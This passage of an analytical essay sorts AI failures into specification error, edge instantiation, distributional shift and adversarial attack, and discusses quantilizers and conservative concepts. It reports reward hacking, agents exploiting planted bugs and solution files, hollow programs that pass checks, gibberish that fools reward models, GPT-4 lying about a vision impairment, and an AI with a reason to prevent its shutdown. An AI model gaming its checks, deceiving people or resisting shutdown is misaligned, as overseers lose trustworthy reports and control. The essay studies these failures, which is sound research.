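Their best evidence that a simple search can defeat a capable judge comes from the board game Go. The researchers trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. They used less than 14 percent of the computing power that had been used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97 percent of its games against a superhuman version. Searching more positions before each move did not fully protect KataGo. An early attack failed once KataGo searched 32 positions, but a later one still won 76 percent of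 games when KataGo searched 10 million, far more than the 2,048 at which it is already much stronger than any human. If a reward model's competence is like KataGo's, a search for its errors can still defeat it even if it is right about nearly everything.

Complete protection against an adversary also limits the harm from edge instantiation. Suppose every option the system accepts has a value of at least v, so that even the worst attack can't push V below v. The option with the highest score is one of the accepted options, so its value is at least v too.

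However, the guarantee has to cover everything the optimiser can reach, and in practice it rarely does. A classifier that withstands every change of 4/255 is secure only for images very close to ordinary ones, which excludes anything like a wax burrito. According to the FAR.AI article, there were no effective defences against unrestricted adversarial examples outside toy settings as of 2023.

A stronger search makes an optimiser more likely to pick something like B but less likely to pick something like C, which an adversary becomes more likely to find. This qualifies the usual argument for treating edge instantiation and adversarial attack as one problem, which is that both searches select for errors and give worse results as they become stronger. Suppose one accepted item in a thousand is poisonous, like C, and has a score that beats exactly half of the other items. An adversary who draws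 items at random and serves the worst finds a poisonous one in about 1 percent of attempts with ten draws, and in 63 percent with a thousand. An optimiser that draws the same way but serves the highest-scoring item picks a poisonous one about once in 50,000 attempts with ten draws, and practically never with a thousand.

FAR.AI's researchers thought there was a 35 percent chance that nobody would ever solve adversarial robustness, and only a 20 percent chance that anyone would solve it before AI transforms the world. The prospects for preventing edge instantiation need not be as poor, because it doesn't require the same worst-case reliability. It requires only that the options near the top of the ranking be good, or that the search stop before it gets to the bad ones.

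### Gibberish that beats good answers

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of a search for text that people recognise as meaningless but that reward models score highly. Their main target was the reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of such models. For each of 100 prompts, they compared eight pieces of gibberish with an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.

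| Text | Average score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random gibberish | −3.4 | 0% |
| Gibberish from the first search | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish from the second search | 43.8 | 100% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The reward model scored GPT-5's story at about 31 and a jumble of programming terms and fragments of several languages at about 44. Against another reward model, the searches succeeded 97.9 and 92.9 percent of the time.

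The results for random gibberish show that strangeness alone doesn't fool these models. They give low scores to nearly all meaningless text, just as random changes to the pixels had little effect on the simplified classifier. The errors are rare, and finding them takes a search. Scoring only part of a text can also miss the error. In the first version of the search, the first seven-eighths of the text scored about 7, still below GPT-5's average, and the score rose above 30 only when the whole text was included.

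Ordinary optimisation usually finds different errors. Reward models are known to overrate long or flattering answers, and even a careful reader may mistake a long answer for a thorough one. Language models often write such answers, so best-of-n sampling finds them easily, but it won't find pages of jumbled code. In reinforcement learning, developers usually add a KL penalty to discourage such unlikely text, but Zhang and colleagues left it out. FAR.AI's researchers observe that reward models overrate gibberish even when developers keep updating them during training, which is why the penalty is needed.

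So a reward model's good performance in ordinary training is very little evidence of how it would fare against an attacker. The attack also doesn't show that ordinary training will end in gibberish, at least while the penalty holds.

The gibberish, though, scores higher than the good answers, so it is more like an option B that the optimiser normally can't reach than like option C. The searches in this study were also ordinary searches for the highest score, hostile only in that the researchers had them explore meaningless text. An attacker can therefore use an optimiser as a tool by choosing a set of options that contains nothing good. An attacker's search and an ordinary optimiser's search have different aims, but what they find depends just as much on the options open to them.

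### Designs that avoid the conflict

If a system's own search can act like an attacker, one response is not to run it. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* proposes that advanced AI be designed so that it and its human operators never come into conflict. Under this principle, the AI's developers should never run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them, even if they expect it to find none.

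Suppose developers don't want an AI to use the internet. They could disconnect its computers, but if the AI still wants to get online, they are relying on having thought of every route it might find. According to the principle, they should first try to build an AI that wouldn't go online even if it could. They should still disconnect it, just as engineers put a concrete shell around a nuclear reactor even though they don't plan on a meltdown. The article compares building an AI that wants to get online and then blocking it to building a toaster with one part that heats the bread and a small refrigerator that cools it down again.

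The principle is hard to follow. An AI sent to fetch coffee can't do so after being switched off, so a thorough search for ways to fetch coffee will include ways to prevent the shutdown. If its developers reward it for having an off switch, it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the switch. If they make it want people to be able to press the switch whenever they choose, it has a reason to influence their choice. Arbital calls how to implement the principle a major open problem.

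### Turner on graders and values

Alex Turner, who denies that capable agents have to search a large set for the highest score, applied the principle in a series of essays from 2022. He considers a common design in which one part of an AI, the actor, proposes plans, and another part, the grader, rates them. If the actor cares only about high ratings, it can exploit any mistake the grader makes in a plan's favour, without tampering with anything. Even if the grader is just a formula that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, the actor will look for plans whose output the formula overestimates.

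Turner illustrates this with two imaginary schoolboys. The first cares only about doing what his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well, while the second cares about actually working hard and behaving well. At first they act alike. Then the first boy notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly better ratings to plans that keep him near the gym. After becoming far more intelligent, he discovers a pattern of scribbles on a blackboard that, seen with his head tilted at 63 degrees, would make his mental model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The second boy has no reason to look for such a pattern.

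The first boy wants a high U, so he would take B and ignore C, which means he isn't an adversary in the sense of the three-option example. But he studies his mother's judgment as a white-box attacker would, so he is much more likely to find its errors than a search that could find them only by chance.

Turner argues that the second boy's values wouldn't have errors he could exploit in the same way, because values guide a search and are not what the search maximises. Turner thinks of a person's liking for sweets as thousands of small influences on what they do. If you removed a few, the person would still like sweets, so the influences don't have to be perfect. People also choose what to think about. An AI that wanted diamonds could predict that studying a plan designed to trick it would leave it with fewer diamonds, so it would not study the plan, even though it would rate the plan very highly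 if it did.

The commenter tailcalled suggested that the second boy might read about brain surgery and ask a friend to operate on him to make him less distractible, which would kill him. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said that the boy would have made a mistake without searching for one. This concession is important because the optimiser in the three-option example wasn't searching for mistakes either, and it still took B.

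Turner argues in defence that the size of the problem depends on how widely an agent searches. Someone choosing among three research projects may be in a bad mood while considering the best one and pick another, which is a loss but not a disaster. But an agent that compares every possible plan will find the one it is most badly mistaken about.

### Caring about a brother imperfectly

In another essay, Turner tests the argument on his own care for his brother, which he doubts is free of errors. As he understands Goodhart's curse, it predicts that if he became vastly more intelligent, those errors would grow until he brought about a future that his brother deeply regretted. He is confident that this wouldn't happen, because he would foresee the danger and refuse to change himself into someone who would do that. He also wouldn't rate countless plans for improving himself and pick the highest-rated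 one, since he already knows that this is a bad way to decide. He points out that billions of people care about each other, and that people are the only general intelligences anyone has observed.

The essay is a dialogue between Turner and an imaginary Yudkowsky, and Turner doesn't claim that the real Yudkowsky would endorse the lines he wrote for him. The character replies that, over many generations, evolution selected people to care for their relatives, so what feels simple depends on complex machinery that an AI won't have. He adds that humans don't search powerfully enough to suffer the worst forms of the curse, and that Turner is wrong to expect an AI to think the way Turner does. Turner answers that evolution explains where the mechanism came from but not why it works, and that nobody has explained what counts as a powerful enough search. Turner ends by admitting that he doesn't know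 what Yudkowsky would say next.

The example shows that an agent can care about someone imperfectly without doing them terrible harm, at least at human levels of intelligence. Beyond that, the evidence is Turner's prediction of what he would do in a situation no one has ever been in. He concedes in a footnote that he may have paid too little attention to how hard it could be to make people more intelligent without changing their values. By the time he published the essay, he found its presentation somewhat confused and thought he understood better where the problems arise, but he published it anyway because he thought something was better than nothing. He has been more satisfied with the argument about graders, which he later called a medium-sized insight that still excited him.

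### Where the critics think the problem went

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted that an agent might trick its grader, but thought that Turner had not compared this risk with the risks of the alternative. Shah argued that any AI that does impressive things must choose its plans very selectively. An AI that chooses plans to win a grader's approval may fool the grader, but one that chooses them according to values it learned in training may have learned values other than the intended ones. Shah asked why the mother should get a boy who values hard work rather than one who values difficult challenges, and who therefore enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, if developers mistakenly reward an AI for a picture of a diamond, it may learn to value pictures of diamonds.

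Turner replied that values can be somewhat wrong without causing a disaster, whereas a grader that badly overrates a single plan can cause one. Shah disagreed about graders, arguing that they don't have to be perfect as long as the agent can't find and exploit their errors. He said a good grader could evaluate the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and stop the AI from becoming more intelligent unless the grader improved too. Turner was about 95 percent confident that nobody would train a grader that was secure against an actor of similar intelligence.

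Shah also described an AI that really values diamonds and wants to make them more efficiently. It finds a process that saves energy but leaves impurities in the stones. With a whole fleet of factories, even a saving of 0.001 percent is worth having, so the AI has a strong reason to make the stones nearly as impure as they can be while still counting as diamonds. One could describe this as a search for errors in its own concept of a diamond, and it looks very much like edge instantiation. Turner replied that this AI would want to avoid errors, while an agent that wants high grades would seek them out.

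Steven Byrnes, who also works on alignment, argued that the conflict was still there but out of view. A programmer wants diamonds, as the programmer understands them, and builds an AI that wants diamonds as the AI understands them. If the two concepts differ, the programmer will think the AI has exploited an edge case, while the AI will think it has found a brilliant new way to make diamonds. The AI isn't deceiving itself, so its wish to avoid self-deception offers no protection. Another commenter made the same point with an AI that values both diamonds and "liemonds", a substitute that its makers don't want. Such an AI may avoid every trick that would fool it and still fill the universe with liemonds.

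After talking to Byrnes, Turner attributed much of their disagreement to his own unclear writing. He explained that he was criticising agents whose main or only goal is a high grade, not every agent that uses a grader to choose between plans. Byrnes compared such an agent to a hedonist, who wants the feeling of having chosen well more than the thing chosen, and Turner did not dispute the comparison.

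The line is difficult to draw in a program. Turner sketched one for an AI that values diamonds. It starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, adopts one that raises the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats until it can't find an improvement. Shah pointed out that this looks like any other search for a high rating. Turner replied that the difference lies in which changes the AI thinks of. An AI rewarded in training for making diamonds will think of ways to make diamonds, while one rewarded for impressing a grader will think of ways to study the grader. He admitted that he still had no satisfactory definition. Shah answered that the comparison would then depend on how people had trained each AI, which Turner's argument had left out.

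Wei Dai, another participant in these discussions, doubted that examining one's own thoughts carefully offers much protection. He argued that people already do what Turner describes and still invent cults and destructive ideologies, sometimes while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as widely as a society does, and encounter just as many dangerous ideas. Turner conceded that such ideas may be more common than he had assumed, but noted that many of their victims had met someone trying to persuade them.

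A commenter also doubted that training could teach an AI to value humans without trouble over what "valuing humans" means. Such an AI might decide to preserve humanity's history but not its people, or to keep everyone alive in a coma. The commenter blamed "genuine vagueness where precision matters" rather than adversarial inputs. A person in a coma is still a living human, so nobody has fooled the AI, and it may have applied its own concept correctly.

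## Sorting failures seen in current AI systems

When an AI system does something nobody wanted, its developers usually know what it did but not why. The same behaviour can fit several of the four failures, but these have different causes, and developers can look for a cause by changing one thing and seeing whether the harm goes away.

### Four substitutions

The preceding comparisons suggest four such tests. They are inferences from those arguments and not an established method.

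One way to test whether selection contributed to a failure is to replace the search with a random draw from the options that the goal accepts. If the harm vanishes, choosing the highest score helped to cause it. Most of the recipes a cooking robot accepts might be odd ones, so it is better to draw from what a cook would normally make, or from what a language model wrote before anyone optimised it, and keep whatever the goal accepts. A few draws are not enough. If 300 draws produce no harm, we can be 95 percent confident only that the rate of harm is below about 1 percent.

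Asking people to rank ordinary options tests for a specification error. If their ranking disagrees with the score, the goal was wrong. Restoring the training conditions, for example by putting the coin back at the end of the level, tests for distributional shift. The test for an attack is to remove any outsider who chose inputs to make the system fail. The caterer doesn't count as an attacker, because he wanted burritos and wasn't trying to cause a failure.

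| Kitchen case | Random draw | People rank ordinary options | Training conditions restored | Outsider removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day's stock sold to the caterer | Harm becomes rarer | They disagree with the score | No change to undo | No attacker |
| Spinach burritos thrown away | No search to replace | They agree | Harm vanishes | No attacker |
| Plaster burrito served | Harm vanishes | They agree | Harm vanishes | Harm vanishes |
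| Wax burrito made | Harm vanishes | They agree | Harm remains | No attacker |

The plaster burrito is positive on three tests. A random draw from the items the robot normally accepts would almost certainly avoid the plaster, because nearly all of them are real burritos. The prankster, however, did the selecting here. Removing the prankster also restores the training conditions, because the training items included no plaster.

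Tests overlap like this because most of these harms need several causes at once. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* attributes reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend, to an oversimplified score combined with strong optimisation. On this account, removing either one prevents the harm. Similarly, if the robot uses its key to the cleaning cupboard and makes a burrito full of candle wax, the owner can prevent the next one by taking back the key or by having the robot choose recipes at random. Both tests correctly identify a cause, and each suggests a repair.

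The tests can also all come out negative when a failure has several causes, each sufficient on its own. If the robot makes wax burritos on the same day that the prankster brings plaster ones, removing either source still leaves inedible burritos on the counter. Developers should therefore remove causes in combination before concluding that none of them matters.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment close to the random-draw test. They trained models to answer safe questions about images and refuse risky ones, and compared each model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. A larger AI model judged which answers were hacks. Their "newly rewarded failure rate" is

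$$\Pr(\text{the new answer is a hack}\mid\text{it earns more reward than the old one}).$$

If this share is higher than the overall share of hacks, the gains in reward go disproportionately to bad answers. It was higher in several settings, including one with the smallest model and a reward that depended only on an answer's structure and strongly favoured refusals. In that setting, 42.6 percent of all answers were hacks. The measure doesn't account for whether the old answer had the same fault, so it is good evidence that optimisation created new failures, but not quite proof.

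The ranking test is also positive, because most people would rank refusing a harmless question below answering it correctly. Such a refusal is ordinary behaviour for a model. When the reward also compared the answer's keywords with those of a reference answer, the share of hacks fell to 25.5 percent. For the largest model, it fell from 18.3 to 11.9 percent. This failure looks like a specification error that optimisation made much worse.

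### A house and a walled-in player

Commenting on *Detect Goodhart and shut down* in 2025, Gillen wrote that current language models don't really cause edge instantiation. He thought this was plausibly because they have many internal tendencies towards normal behaviour and act a little like quantilizers by default. He wasn't sure this would stay true of a similar system creative enough to find really unusual plans.

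A commenter said that language models already show edge instantiation when they are given a goal in a strange situation. In the video game Minecraft, someone asked an agent running on Claude, Anthropic's language model, to collect wood, and it took the wood from a player's house. An agent asked to protect a player kept teleporting to the player and building walls around them whenever monsters were near, which kept the player safe but unable to move or enjoy the game.

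Gillen granted that such agents might be somewhat creative, but he thought the house was a poor example and looked more like a limit on what the agent could observe. The agent's observation log would help settle this. If the log listed nearby blocks of wood but didn't indicate that they formed a house, the agent failed to perceive the house, and none of the four terms applies.

The commenter answered that several failures can happen at once, and that telling the agent not to break the house would have prevented this one. Testing that warning would be useful, because an agent that can't recognise a house can't obey the warning. If the warning works, the agent could probably already recognise the house, and the original instruction had left out a requirement. The warning might also work by making the agent look more carefully, which one could check by giving another agent a general reminder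 to look around first.

Even if the agent knew it was taking wood from a house, this would be a weak case of edge instantiation. The wood was ordinary, and the house may have been the nearest source. Almost anyone would prefer wood from a tree, but the instruction "collect wood" doesn't distinguish between the two. That is a specification error about ordinary options, unless a random choice among the sources within reach would have picked the house much less often.

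The walled-in player is a better candidate for edge instantiation. More walls mean fewer ways for a monster to get in, and the instruction didn't mention freedom of movement, so this fits Russell's remark about unconstrained variables. We would need to know whether the agent compared several ways of protecting the player, such as building walls or fighting the monsters, and chose the safest. If a random choice among such plans would usually leave the player free, then choosing the safest one caused the confinement. But Minecraft players often wall themselves in at night, and the model may just have copied them, in which case the agent would build the walls however little it searched.

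Another experiment in Minecraft gives some support to Gillen's idea about normal behaviour. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI project that trained agents to imitate human players and then rewarded them for obtaining items. A display glitch could make an item appear in the inventory when the agent hadn't made it, and the reward still counted it. An agent that had imitated all kinds of play learned to use the glitch, but one that had imitated only the opening minutes, when people reliably make their basic tools, didn't. The researchers suspected that the second agent's stronger habit of normal play protected it. It also had better options, since the glitch produced only useless copies and the more valuable items require real tools.

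### Twelve cases from a catalogue

*AI Finds A Way* collects 26 such stories from the work of more than 100 researchers, including 16 that were previously unpublished. Twelve are about reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues attribute six of these to a flawed reward and six to a flawed environment, such as a bug in a simulator, but they call the boundary between the two categories fuzzy.

Whether a failure is listed as a flawed environment or a flawed reward depends partly on how people fixed it. In a battle game based on StarCraft II, agents learned to leave the area in which they had control, so that the game's built-in program took over and fought for them. The researchers changed how the area's boundary worked, and Dharna and colleagues' catalogue lists the failure as a flawed environment. Dharna and colleagues say they would have listed it as a flawed reward if the researchers had penalised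 the agents instead. The agents' behaviour would have been the same in both cases, so we can't tell from these headings whether it was edge instantiation.

The verdicts below come from applying the four tests to the published descriptions, not to the systems themselves. Some are debatable.

| Case | Flaw in the catalogue | What happened | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Reward | The boat circled to hit targets and never finished | Specification error |
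| StarCraft II shields | Reward | Agents let enemy shields recover, then damaged them again | Specification error |
| Exploring in Pokémon | Reward | The agent stayed near moving water and flowers, which counted as new sights | Specification error |
| Robot claw | Reward | The claw moved in front of an object and seemed to hold it | Edge instantiation |
| Photographs into maps | Reward | The model hid details of the photograph in the map | Edge instantiation |
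| Robot training | Reward | A program that set challenges seemed to favour one of two agents | Unclear |
| Hide-and-seek | Environment | Hiders ran away forever, holding a wall behind them | Edge instantiation |
| Walking robot | Environment | The robot slid along on its hips | Perhaps no failure |
| Doom | Environment | The agent stopped simulated monsters from shooting | Edge instantiation |
| StarCraft II control | Environment | The game's own program fought for the agents | Edge instantiation |
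| Evolved circuit | Environment | The circuit picked up radio signals instead of producing its own | Edge instantiation |
| Test for robots | Environment | GPT-4 told a worker that it had a vision impairment | Not clearly a search |

That makes three specification errors, six likely cases of edge instantiation and three that fit neither category well. People could have found each specification error by comparing two ordinary stretches of play. For example, the StarCraft II reward counted damage to shields that regenerate, so repeatedly damaging an enemy earned more reward than defeating it.

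All three come from the flawed rewards, while four of the six cases of edge instantiation come from the flawed environments. This makes sense because a flaw in the environment is usually an option that the designers didn't know was there. In hide-and-seek, the designers pictured players hiding behind objects, but the first version of the playground had no outer edge.

These numbers are weak evidence of how common each failure is. People are more likely to report surprising results than a badly chosen goal that produces mediocre behaviour, so the catalogue probably overrepresents edge instantiation.

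The robot claw example shows that the ranking test works only when the people ranking have good information. People watched video clips and chose the one where the robot seemed closer to grasping the object, and their choices determined the reward. They would have agreed with the claw's score because it looked like a grasp from the camera's angle, but a second angle would have changed their minds. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

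The researchers trained an agent to play Doom entirely inside a neural network's imitation of the video game. The agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing, which doesn't work in the real game. The researchers called this an adversarial policy and explained that such a policy usually fails because it visits situations far from the training distribution, where the imitation is wrong. The case therefore resembles both an adversarial attack and distributional shift, although no outsider was involved and the agent's own search for a high score led it to those situations. The error was in the predictions about what each move would do, not in the goal of surviving.

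The catalogue's later chapters contain more false positives of this kind. In NetHack, a dungeon game, one task is to reach a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon. One agent was scored as successful in 40 percent of its attempts, much better than earlier methods. It stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make other monsters change their appearance at random. When one of them looked like the Oracle, the program that checked for success accepted it. Dharna and colleagues report the researchers' guess that the new method found this trick, which earlier agents never had, because it explored the game more thoroughly. That would fit with the failure depending on the strength of the search.

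Rainbow Teaming searched for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, using a second model to score how unsafe each answer was. The search began to find strange prompts for which the second model rated safe answers as unsafe. Because the researchers meant to attack only the first model, the search was an adversarial attack on that model and edge instantiation with respect to the second.

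Extreme but genuine cases also occur. An OpenAI team accidentally trained a language model too hard on a score for positive sentiment, and it steered every story the testers tried towards a wedding party, which really was positive. Paul Christiano, who led the team, suggested that the scoring model was weak and more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding scored highest however the story began. Choosing at random from the positive stories would have restored the variety. But people would also have preferred a story that stayed on its subject, which the score didn't measure.

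The example that could have been the most expensive comes from nuclear fusion. A neural network learned to control the hot plasma in an experimental reactor and kept it stable for two seconds. But it used magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine, and the physicists asked the researchers not to do it again. The plasma was stable, so recognizing stable plasma better wouldn't have helped. The researchers removed those coils from the network's options and retrained it, and it learned to control the plasma without them.

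### Exploits that researchers planted

It is hard to tell afterwards whether an agent meant to exploit something. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) made detection easier by planting the exploits themselves. They had language models play text games such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, with access to a small set of files. In some games, a hidden file contained the solution or the game's code had a bug that made winning easier. In two-player games, the model could read its opponent's instructions or add text to what the opponent saw. Software recorded every use of these exploits.

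Twelve models played 21 games, in runs of three games each. On average, they exploited a bug in 34.8 percent of runs, read the opponent's instructions in 17.5 percent, opened the solution file in 12.7 percent and tried to add text for the opponent in 3.8 percent. The mean across these four behaviors was 17.2 percent, ranging from 8.5 to 28.5 percent for individual models.

This first appears to be specification error. The Wordle instructions, for example, didn't specify whether the model could open other files. Roth and colleagues left such gaps on purpose because real instructions have them too. Copying an answer from a file is also an ordinary way to cheat, and few people would rate it as highly as solving the puzzle.

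Roth and colleagues added the missing rule to the instructions for five of the models. Telling the models to follow the rules reduced the rate of cheating, and explicitly forbidding hacks reduced it further, but not to zero. An error in the instructions can't explain the cheating that remained. The models may have learned in training to prioritize winning over such rules, or they may follow instructions imperfectly.

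The effect of difficulty suggests that selection also matters. The researchers made three of the games harder in five steps, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. In most combinations of model and game, the five models cheated more as difficulty rose. The planted exploits were the same at every level, but honest wins became less likely, so exploits had less competition from honest strategies. Another possible explanation is that models explore more when they get stuck.

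Some of the recorded hacks may have been accidents. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity or set off a bug without understanding it. A program that opened files and made moves at random would give a baseline for how often such accidents happen. Some evidence points against accidents. Models that had once used the hidden solution in Wordle almost always used it again in later games, and some models acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them.

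On balance, most of these cases are closer to specification error than to edge instantiation. Because the researchers planted the exploits, the rates measure how often models use a readily available loophole, not how often a search would discover one in ordinary work.

### Labels based on behaviour

Larger datasets mostly sort failures by what the system did. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines eleven datasets into 92,761 examples, and its categories include padding an answer and overwriting the code that computes the reward. Sorting by behaviour is useful for training detectors, but the same behaviour can have different causes. Padding is a case of edge instantiation if the score ranks normal answers correctly and fails only for enormously long ones. If a padded answer scores higher than a concise one even at normal lengths, the goal was wrong about ordinary options.

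*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) assigns types of exploit to the variants of Goodhart's law, using Terminal-Wrench, a collection of 3,632 exploits by AI agents on command-line tasks. It classifies "hollow implementations" (2,243 entries), programs that pass the checks without doing the work, as extremal Goodhart, the variant closest to edge instantiation. Reading the checking program to find the expected output is classified as adversarial, and satisfying the letter of a rule but not its purpose as causal. The paper also says that every exploit corresponds to a specification failure, a gap between what the checks cover and what the task was for.

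Both labels can be right, but extremal Goodhart implies that the checks were a good guide until the agent optimized harder. A hollow program isn't evidence of this, because it may be the first thing the agent tried. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) make the general point in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that the variants are only candidate explanations until someone has evidence of the mechanism. The adversarial label is doubtful because Manheim and Garrabrant reserved that variant for another agent with different aims, whereas here the system that reads the checking program is the one doing the task.

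Terminal-Wrench has a more basic problem as a source of examples. Its builders got the exploits by adding a passage to the agents' instructions encouraging them to hack. By the outsider test, this makes the exploits more like the work of a hired attacker than accidents of an ordinary search. The collection also includes runs by agents that never saw the passage, but only runs that solved the task legitimately, so it can't show how often those agents would have cheated unprompted. To find out how many of the 2,243 hollow programs are edge instantiation, someone would have to run the same tasks without the passage, vary how hard the agents search, and see when the hollow programs appear.

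## Methods that limit the search

If an agent writes hollow programs only when it searches hard, its developers can prevent this by limiting the search, without finding every fault in the checks. Most of the methods researchers have proposed for limiting the search depend on knowing what ordinary options look like, and they fail when that knowledge is poor.

### Conservative concepts

The kitchen robot learned the simplest rule that fit its labels, and simple rules often accept far more than the examples. A conservative concept is a rule that is still fairly simple but accepts as few other things as possible. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* illustrates the idea with numbers. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept, and 4, 14 and 28 do not. All of these rules fit the seven labels:

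| Rule | How many numbers it accepts | Largest number it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many | None |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 19 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 19 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 19 |

A learner that selects only for simplicity picks "all odd numbers", and a search for the largest member then reaches numbers nothing like the examples. Adding a range stops the search at 19, a known member. The prime rule is narrower still, because it also excludes 9 and 15. The last rule is the safest, but a robot with a similar rule for burritos could only copy the owner's twenty-five burritos molecule by molecule.

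One commenter doubted that the prime rule is simpler than a list of four numbers, and thought more examples were needed to justify introducing the idea of a prime. Bayesian reasoning can check this. If each example is drawn at random from the concept, the probability of these four draws in this order is 1/4⁴, or 1 in 256, under the list and 1/7⁴, or 1 in 2,401, under the prime rule. The examples favour the list by about nine to one, so we should prefer the prime rule only if we found it more than nine times as plausible to begin with. The same calculation counts heavily against broad rules such as the odd numbers up to 1,000, under which the probability is 1 in 62.5 billion. Positive examples can therefore narrow a concept even when nobody has thought of the right counter-example.

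The owner's forty items included no poisoned burrito, so the simplest rule need not exclude one. If she adds a burrito laced with botulinum toxin and labels it as bad, the robot may still accept one laced with ricin. If she adds that as well, it may still accept one laced with radioactive iodine. A rule that stays close to her own burritos excludes all three poisons, along with others she has never heard of, because none of those burritos contained poison.

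A narrow concept excludes bad examples only if it covers the right properties. A poisoned burrito can have the same shape, length, weight, temperature and colour as a good one, so no rule based only on those measurements can tell them apart, however narrow. The concept has to cover what causes the measurements, such as the ingredients. A participant in the discussion on Arbital's page recalled a case he had heard from the AI researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot, and then to do whatever it would recognise as success. The robot held the block where it looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot, although it was far away. He thought that adding data about the positions of the robot's joints had fixed the problem.

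Developers can apply the same restriction to plans. A robot that plans conservatively makes burritos the usual way, by cooking, and uses buckets to fill a cauldron. Alternatively, it can propose an unusual plan but flag the unusual steps and ask a person about them. Unlike narrowing the concept, this also helps when the result is a genuine but extreme example of the concept, such as the full cauldron in the flooded workshop.

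A drawback of conservatism is that the robot would reject the spinach burritos, so its menu could be shorter than a less cautious robot's. Conservatism also doesn't stop the robot from searching for the highest score among ordinary-looking recipes, so it will still find any error that remains among them, such as one involving ordinary beans that someone has kept warm for too long.

### Whether a good judge makes caution unnecessary

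Paul Christiano (2016) objected that designers might not have to build in conservatism. He distinguished two situations. In one, developers hope that an AI will extend the concept of a burrito to new cases in the way they intended, which he considered hopeless. In the other, they have a judge, which is a process they can run, and a burrito is whatever the judge would accept given enough time. The AI earns reward when the judge approves. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, an AI that has learned it can earn high reward by making only definite burritos, so it would avoid doubtful cases without anyone telling it to.

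Yudkowsky replied that generalising conservatively from a few burritos seemed much simpler than defining such a judge, because the definition might have to cover every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a judge that the AI couldn't tamper with and that would catch poisons its builders didn't know about.

Christiano thought the answer depended on how powerful the judge has to be. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build, but suspected that one modestly more powerful than the AI would be enough. If developers had it check only 1 percent of the burritos, it could use 50 times as much computation on each one as the AI did, and total computation would rise by only half. The judge could also assess the steps of a plan before the AI carries them out, and inspect the computation that produced the plan.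 He conceded that just asking the judge to rate the burrito wouldn't work, because the AI might think of a trick that the judge doesn't. He said this was probably the biggest open problem for his approach.

A short search found gibberish that some of the best available reward models scored above GPT-5's answers, which supports Yudkowsky's doubts about judges. The result is weaker evidence against Christiano's proposal, because those models were given only the finished text and not the process that produced it.

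Another comment in the discussion suggested a compromise. The AI could consider many hypotheses about what "burrito" means and make the thing most likely to be a burrito, instead of the most burrito-like thing. The reply was that this might not be conservative either. Suppose the good examples are fresh and the bad ones stale. The AI could raise the probability that its product is a burrito by removing every trace of staleness, and end up with something fresher than any real burrito. A hypothesis that burritos can be too fresh would prevent this, but only if the AI happened to consider it.

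The participants saw this partly as an empirical question, though one worried that experiments might not settle it in time. A small model might seem to learn a concept perfectly only because its developers tested it on the kinds of problems they had trained it on.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to limit how hard a system selects. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. A quantilizer works as follows:

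1. Choose a base distribution γ (gamma) of ordinary options, such as the recipes a cook might make, each weighted by how likely the cook is to make it.
2. Rank the options by their score U.
3. Keep the top fraction q of the distribution and discard the rest.
4. Pick one of the remaining options at random, in proportion to γ.

With q = 1 percent, a kitchen robot could generate 10,000 recipes from γ, keep the 100 highest-scoring ones and cook one of those at random. If q is 100 percent, the robot copies the cook, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to things the cook might do.

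Discarding everything outside the top fraction makes each remaining option 1/q times as likely as before, apart from any option on the borderline, which gains less. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states this as a lemma. If Q(x) is the probability that the quantilizer picks x, then

$$Q(x)\le\frac{\gamma(x)}{q}.$$

Let c(x) be the harm that option x does, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all the options gives

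$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]=\sum_x Q(x)\,c(x)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_x\gamma(x)\,c(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]}{q}.$$

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the harm that ordinary options do. This is the earlier likelihood-ratio bound with k = 1/q, and it holds for every c, so the designers don't need to know which options are harmful.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 ordinary recipes makes a customer ill. With q = 1 percent, the risk is at most 100 times as high, or 1 percent. With q = 0.01 percent, it is at most 10,000 times as high, which is 100 percent, so the bound promises nothing. That worst case occurs if all the harmful recipes are at the top of the ranking, where the quantilizer then chooses nothing else. If the scores are normally distributed, we can compare the risk with what the robot gains:

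| q | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Highest possible risk of illness |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 100% |

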